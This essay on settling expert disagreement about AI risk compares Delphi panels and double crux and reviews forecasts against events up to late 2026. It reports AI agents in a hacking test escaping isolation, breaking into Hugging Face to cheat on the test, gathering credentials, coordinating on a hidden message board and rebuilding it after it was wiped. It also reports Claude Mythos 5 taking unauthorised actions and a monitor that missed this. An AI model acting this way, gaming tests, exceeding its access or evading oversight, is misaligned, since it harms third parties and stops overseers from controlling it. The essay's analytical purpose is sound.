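Double crux comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that has run workshops on reasoning. Two people look for a claim they disagree about that would lead either of them to revise their view on the main question if they turned out to be wrong about it. Suppose Ana thinks a dangerous AI would behave well in tests and Ben thinks it wouldn't. If Ana would cut her estimate of extinction risk to 2% if she learned that Ben was right, and Ben would raise his to 10% if he learned that Ana was right, they have found a double crux. They can then discuss how to detect deception instead of arguing about extinction.

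| | Delphi | Double crux |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | An anonymous panel | Usually two people in conversation |
| What they exchange | Estimates and short reasons, through an organiser | The beliefs on which their conclusions depend |
| Intended result | A better group estimate | A question that both want to answer |
| Evidence | Controlled experiments, mostly on questions with known answers | Mainly workshop experience and worked examples |
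| Typical failure | People drift towards the middle without a good reason | No single belief accounts for the disagreement |

Delphi has better evidence behind it. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of people's separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Anonymity helps because people don't have to defer to a famous colleague, and it may also limit group polarization. But many participants in these experiments were students answering general-knowledge questions, and skill at those may have little to do with skill at forecasting an unprecedented event.

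Saeri and colleagues' survey on AI risks followed the Delphi pattern but had no comparison group, so we can't tell what the extra rounds achieved. A single summary can also hide a split between two camps on a panel. If half the members agree with Ana and half with Ben, the average is a figure that nobody believes, and members who move towards it may only be compromising.

The usual objection to double crux is that people often hold a view for many reasons, and refuting any one of them wouldn't change their mind. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about forecasting, made this argument in 2017. The 2023 AI-risk collaboration provides some support for it, since even its best convergent crux was expected to close only about 5% of the median pair's disagreement. However, its participants were looking for events that could soon be checked, while people using double crux can also choose a question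 of theory or definition.

### What a trial with AI experts would need

None of the studies described here randomly assigned AI experts to talk to their opponents or not, and none brought together people who hold the extinction-risk and economic-substitution positions. Researchers could test what dialogue between these two groups achieves by randomly assigning experts like Ana and Ben to a Delphi panel, to double crux conversations, or to reading the same material alone.

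The trial would have to be much larger than the 2023 collaboration. It would need about 64 people in each group, or 192 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two of the groups. Recruiting that many seems possible, because Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 250 people in each group, and there may not be enough willing experts.

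The researchers should measure changes in the odds as well as in percentage points. They could also ask about both jobs and the control of AI systems, using questions whose answers will be known within a year or two. Then they could check whether the people who changed their minds also became better forecasters.

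## What has happened since the forecasts were made

Some of the forecasts from the 2022 tournament and the 2023 adversarial collaboration have now reached their resolution dates. Most of these concern what AI can do, and a few whether people can control it. Hardly any concern how much human work AI has replaced, so the best evidence on economic substitution comes from other sources.

### Mathematical gold came early

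In the 2022 tournament, the median expert expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute worked out how much probability each group had given to this result and to the scores that AI had reached on three standard tests:

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
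|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, and overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This may partly explain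 why the two groups were similarly accurate overall.

Across all 38 questions that had resolved, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse. But individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions favored these rules because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend rule.

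People who expected very fast progress have also made inaccurate forecasts. In February 2026 the *AI 2027* team graded its own scenario and found that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The revenue of the leading AI companies has since exceeded the scenario's projections.

### Why a tie says little about 2100

The AI results favour the experts over the other group, but perhaps only weakly. If each group counts as a single forecaster, the four results favour the experts by factors of about 3.7, 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2, which multiply to about 65 if the results are independent. But one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, could explain all four. In that case, the combined evidence favours the experts by a factor closer to two to four.

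It is also evidence about AI's abilities, and the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration already expected powerful AI by 2100. The questions whose deadlines had passed covered weapons, energy and AI progress, so they did not test anyone's views about controlling AI.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about the long term. The correlations were all close to zero. A clear correlation would have been some reason to favor the more accurate forecasters' view. Short-range skill could still be relevant, because 38 questions, many of them easy, don't separate good forecasters from average ones very well.

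The next batch of questions comes due in 2030 and should be more revealing. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Two others concern economic substitution, which the first batch barely touched: the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of American output that comes from software and information services.

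### Where the 2023 cruxes stand

In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues specified what would settle each of their proposed cruxes. The table gives the decisive wording for some of the strongest cruxes and for two others that were apparently settled in 2026. The percentages are each group's median forecast of the probability that the event would happen by 2030.

| Event | Concerned | Skeptics | December 2026 |
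|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate, acquire resources and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'" | 25% | 1% | Apparently still open |
| Three of five alignment researchers say their estimate of existential catastrophe "has halved" | 20% | 3% | Open, and looking less likely |
| The median superforecaster gives AI "a 5% or greater probability" of causing extinction | 30% | 5% | Depends on a survey in 2030 |
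| Two major powers "declare war officially to each other" for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | Hasn't happened |
| The computing power needed for a leading result has "dropped by 100x within a one-month period" | 15% | 2% | No known case |
| Developers try "to disable or destroy an AI system of their own creation" after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | Almost certainly yes |
| AI is "responsible for the solution" to one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | Yes, subject to a panel's ruling |

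The Riemann hypothesis, one of the problems listed in the mathematics question, was proved with AI assistance in November 2026, but even a result this important can matter little to the dispute. The skeptics had thought such a success twice as likely as the concerned group had. The question had no value to the median skeptic as a guide to catastrophe, and for the median concerned participant it had 0.29% of the value of a perfect question. A proof like this is better evidence of whether AI can do researchers' work than of whether people can control AI.

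On the question about alignment researchers, the evidence has moved the other way. Paul Christiano, one of the five, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell* (Forbes Australia, November 2026). He gave no figure for existential catastrophe, and a takeover might stop short of one, so the remark doesn't settle whether his estimate has halved, but it suggests that it hasn't. Nate Soares, another of the five, was still arguing at Harvard in March that AI threatens human extinction. If neither halves his estimate by 2030, the event can only happen if Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah all halve theirs.

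If it doesn't happen, the two groups should end up further apart, with the concerned group's median estimate rising to about 32%.

A pause in AI development would also have reassured the concerned group, lowering its median estimate to 9%. The 2023 wording calls for "enforced international agreements" lasting at least six months. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, its first such pause over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This falls far short of what the 2023 wording requires.

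### The 2026 break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The models escaped their isolated test computers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for ways to cheat on the test. METR and the safety group Redwood Research investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

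This looks like the event that was the best convergent crux in 2023, but the wording of the crux requires three abilities, which evaluators must find in the real world or in tests that closely resemble it. Evaluators can set their own standard for what counts as effective, and if several of them disagree, a panel determines what most of them believe.

The agents acquired resources. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes. This is close to what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, since the underlying goal was only to pass a test.

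The replication forecast matches events less well. Agents recruited one another and handed over unfinished work, but OpenAI had started all of them. Neither OpenAI's account nor Greenblatt's describes a model copying itself to outside computers and running there.

The evidence on whether the agents could evade deactivation is mixed. Early in July OpenAI rebuilt the system that carried the message board, which wiped the messages, and the agents soon set up another board. But Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its systems, and OpenAI shut down the test runs once it understood what was happening. Some agents ended their own runs to find out how the scoring worked and pass the answer to the others. An agent that put its own survival first wouldn't do that, although a group can gain when one member sacrifices itself.

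Nobody stopped the agents for a long time, and they didn't have to resist anyone to keep going. They left their first message in mid-May, and a team inside OpenAI noticed the board and some forbidden internet access later that month. The people who handled the first security problem in July didn't know what that team had seen. An alert on 19 July exposed the whole affair.

METR and Redwood weren't trying to settle the 2023 question. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour and reasoning, but not how well the safeguards worked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closer to a formal finding. It concluded that AI agents working inside the participating companies "plausibly had" the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. This does not show that the agents could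 keep one going while people tried to shut it down.

The incident fits the question about shutting down a power-seeking system much better. Qualifying behaviour includes autonomous hacking, and the system must have cost at least $10 million to develop. The models had instructions to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) said it afterwards "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model mainly responsible. The company hasn't published the model's cost, but the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its leading products, so it almost certainly cost more than $10 million.

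If the event counts, the 2023 answers imply that the median concerned participant should have moved from 25% to 30%, and the median skeptic from 0.1% to 0.2%. The two sides would then be about five percentage points further apart, but closer in relative terms, because the concerned estimate would be 150 times the skeptical one instead of 250 times.

Anthropic found a different pattern when it assessed four break-ins by its Claude models in September 2026. In each, a single copy of a model worked alone. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. Anthropic found no coordination, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. One model, Claude Mythos 5, looked for money to buy a phone number it needed, which is a very small-scale form of acquiring resources. None of the four incidents came close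 to combining the three abilities.

However, a faulty connection can't explain every case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

### AI and paid work

None of the 2023 questions with a 2030 deadline asked directly whether AI was replacing workers. The Remote Labor Index, which comes closer to measuring this, tests AI agents on freelance projects that people had been paid to do and measures how often their work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both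 Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can take over 41.3% of freelance work, because somebody has to check which projects it got wrong. Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $1,000, an AI attempt costs almost nothing, and checking it costs $200. The client tries AI first and hires the freelancer if the attempt fails.

| AI's success rate | Average cost of trying AI first |
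|---|---|
| 2.5% | $200 + 97.5% × $1,000 = $1,175 |
| 21% | $200 + 79% × $1,000 = $990 |
| 41.3% | $200 + 58.7% × $1,000 = $787 |

This client should not have used the best AI agent of October 2025, but the best agent of November 2026 cuts the client's costs by a fifth and replaces freelancers on two projects in five. AI use can therefore stay near zero for years, then jump once the success rate is high enough for the savings to exceed the cost of checking the work. Where checking is more expensive, the jump would come later, so the same success rate could lead to substantial use in graphic design but none yet in law.

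Clients' behaviour has had little visible effect on national output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the money spent on data centres goes to imports. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

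Even if the whole 0.6% had come in one year, it would have closed less than a third of the gap between ordinary growth of about 2% and the 4% average in the 2023 question on growth. It is also the wrong kind of growth for judging substitution, because it comes from construction and rising share prices, both of which could continue if AI replaced nobody. If the building boom ended, GDP could suffer even while AI continued to take over tasks.

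The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from firms hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

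The report suggests AI as a possible cause, but the timing gives some reason to doubt it. The fall began a month after GPT-4 came out, and two and a half years later the best agent could still complete only one freelance project in 40. AI may have helped individual workers do more before it could finish projects alone, and employers may have stopped hiring because they expected better AI soon. But higher interest rates and a correction after the hiring spree of 2021 and 2022 could also have cut white-collar hiring. The figure of 1.5 million missing jobs also assumes that the old trend would have continued, and if it was never going to last, some of the shortfall would have happened without AI.

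Researchers could better judge whether AI reduced hiring by checking whether hiring fell most in the occupations whose projects AI can now complete, and whether it fell further after the scores jumped. A slump that began in all occupations in 2023 and didn't deepen in 2026 would suggest a different cause.

For now, someone who expects economic substitution soon can cite the 16-fold rise in the Remote Labor Index, and someone who holds the normal-technology position can cite Furman's figure. The index measures ability and Furman's figure measures effects on output, so both can be right, but neither is evidence about extinction.

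### Who has changed their mind

Anthropic's change of mind about its own models is the best documented of 2026. In July it described the first three break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the behaviour was misaligned.

Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. If the model had attacked only because it thought nothing was real, stronger evidence that the situation was real should have stopped it. Stronger evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. From these experiments, Anthropic concluded that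 the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

This worked because the two explanations predicted different behaviour in a test that took weeks. The result changed Anthropic's opinion of how severe such failures can be. That is a smaller change than persuading a skeptic about extinction, since Anthropic had taken that danger seriously from the start.

It is harder to find people who have switched camps. Christiano was already worried, so the Toronto warning reflects a shorter timeline more than a change of camp. But it does not fit easily with his position in the 2021 argument with Yudkowsky about whether economic transformation or danger would come first. A takeover within three years of Furman's "debatable" productivity gains would look more like Yudkowsky's forecast, unless the economy transformed very quickly before the takeover.

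The superforecasters have moved slightly towards the experts on how much AI will matter by 2040, but this doesn't show that they have become more worried about extinction. There is also little public sign that prominent skeptics such as LeCun, Narayanan or Kapoor have raised their estimates of extinction risk since the break-ins.

Part of the reason may be that the break-ins support several views. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" and said it might have to slow the growth of its models' capabilities so safeguards could keep up. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said in OpenAI's announcement that the incident "proves a point we've long believed", namely that safety will come from openness and from giving every defender broad access to AI. His position is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for resilience and nearly the opposite of what most people who fear extinction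 would recommend.

The reaction to the break-ins can also be read both ways. James, a skeptic in the 2023 collaboration, had predicted that if evaluators found dangerous abilities, people would "ramp up alignment and guardrail efforts". OpenAI did tighten its controls, spend more on monitoring and delay its Astra model. But it told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. Its own rules had required a pause because it rated Astra a critical cybersecurity risk, and a version of Astra was on sale by November. James could argue that the rules worked, while a member of the concerned group could object that the pause lasted only two weeks.

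Anthropic's follow-up tests also offer evidence for both sides. In a replica of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Barnett and colleagues expect each version to be safer than the last, so they would predict such a drop. But the newer models acted only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the 30% rate may be a poor guide to their behavior in a real system. One kind of monitor Anthropic tested would also have missed the original incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning. People who fear that AI will learn to look safe have more reason to focus on the monitor's failure than on the 30% rate.

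The 22 people from the 2023 collaboration would be worth surveying again before 2030. They recorded in advance how a shutdown like OpenAI's would change their estimates. A new survey could show whether their estimates changed, and whether those whose estimates stayed the same now think the shutdown was not the event they had in mind.
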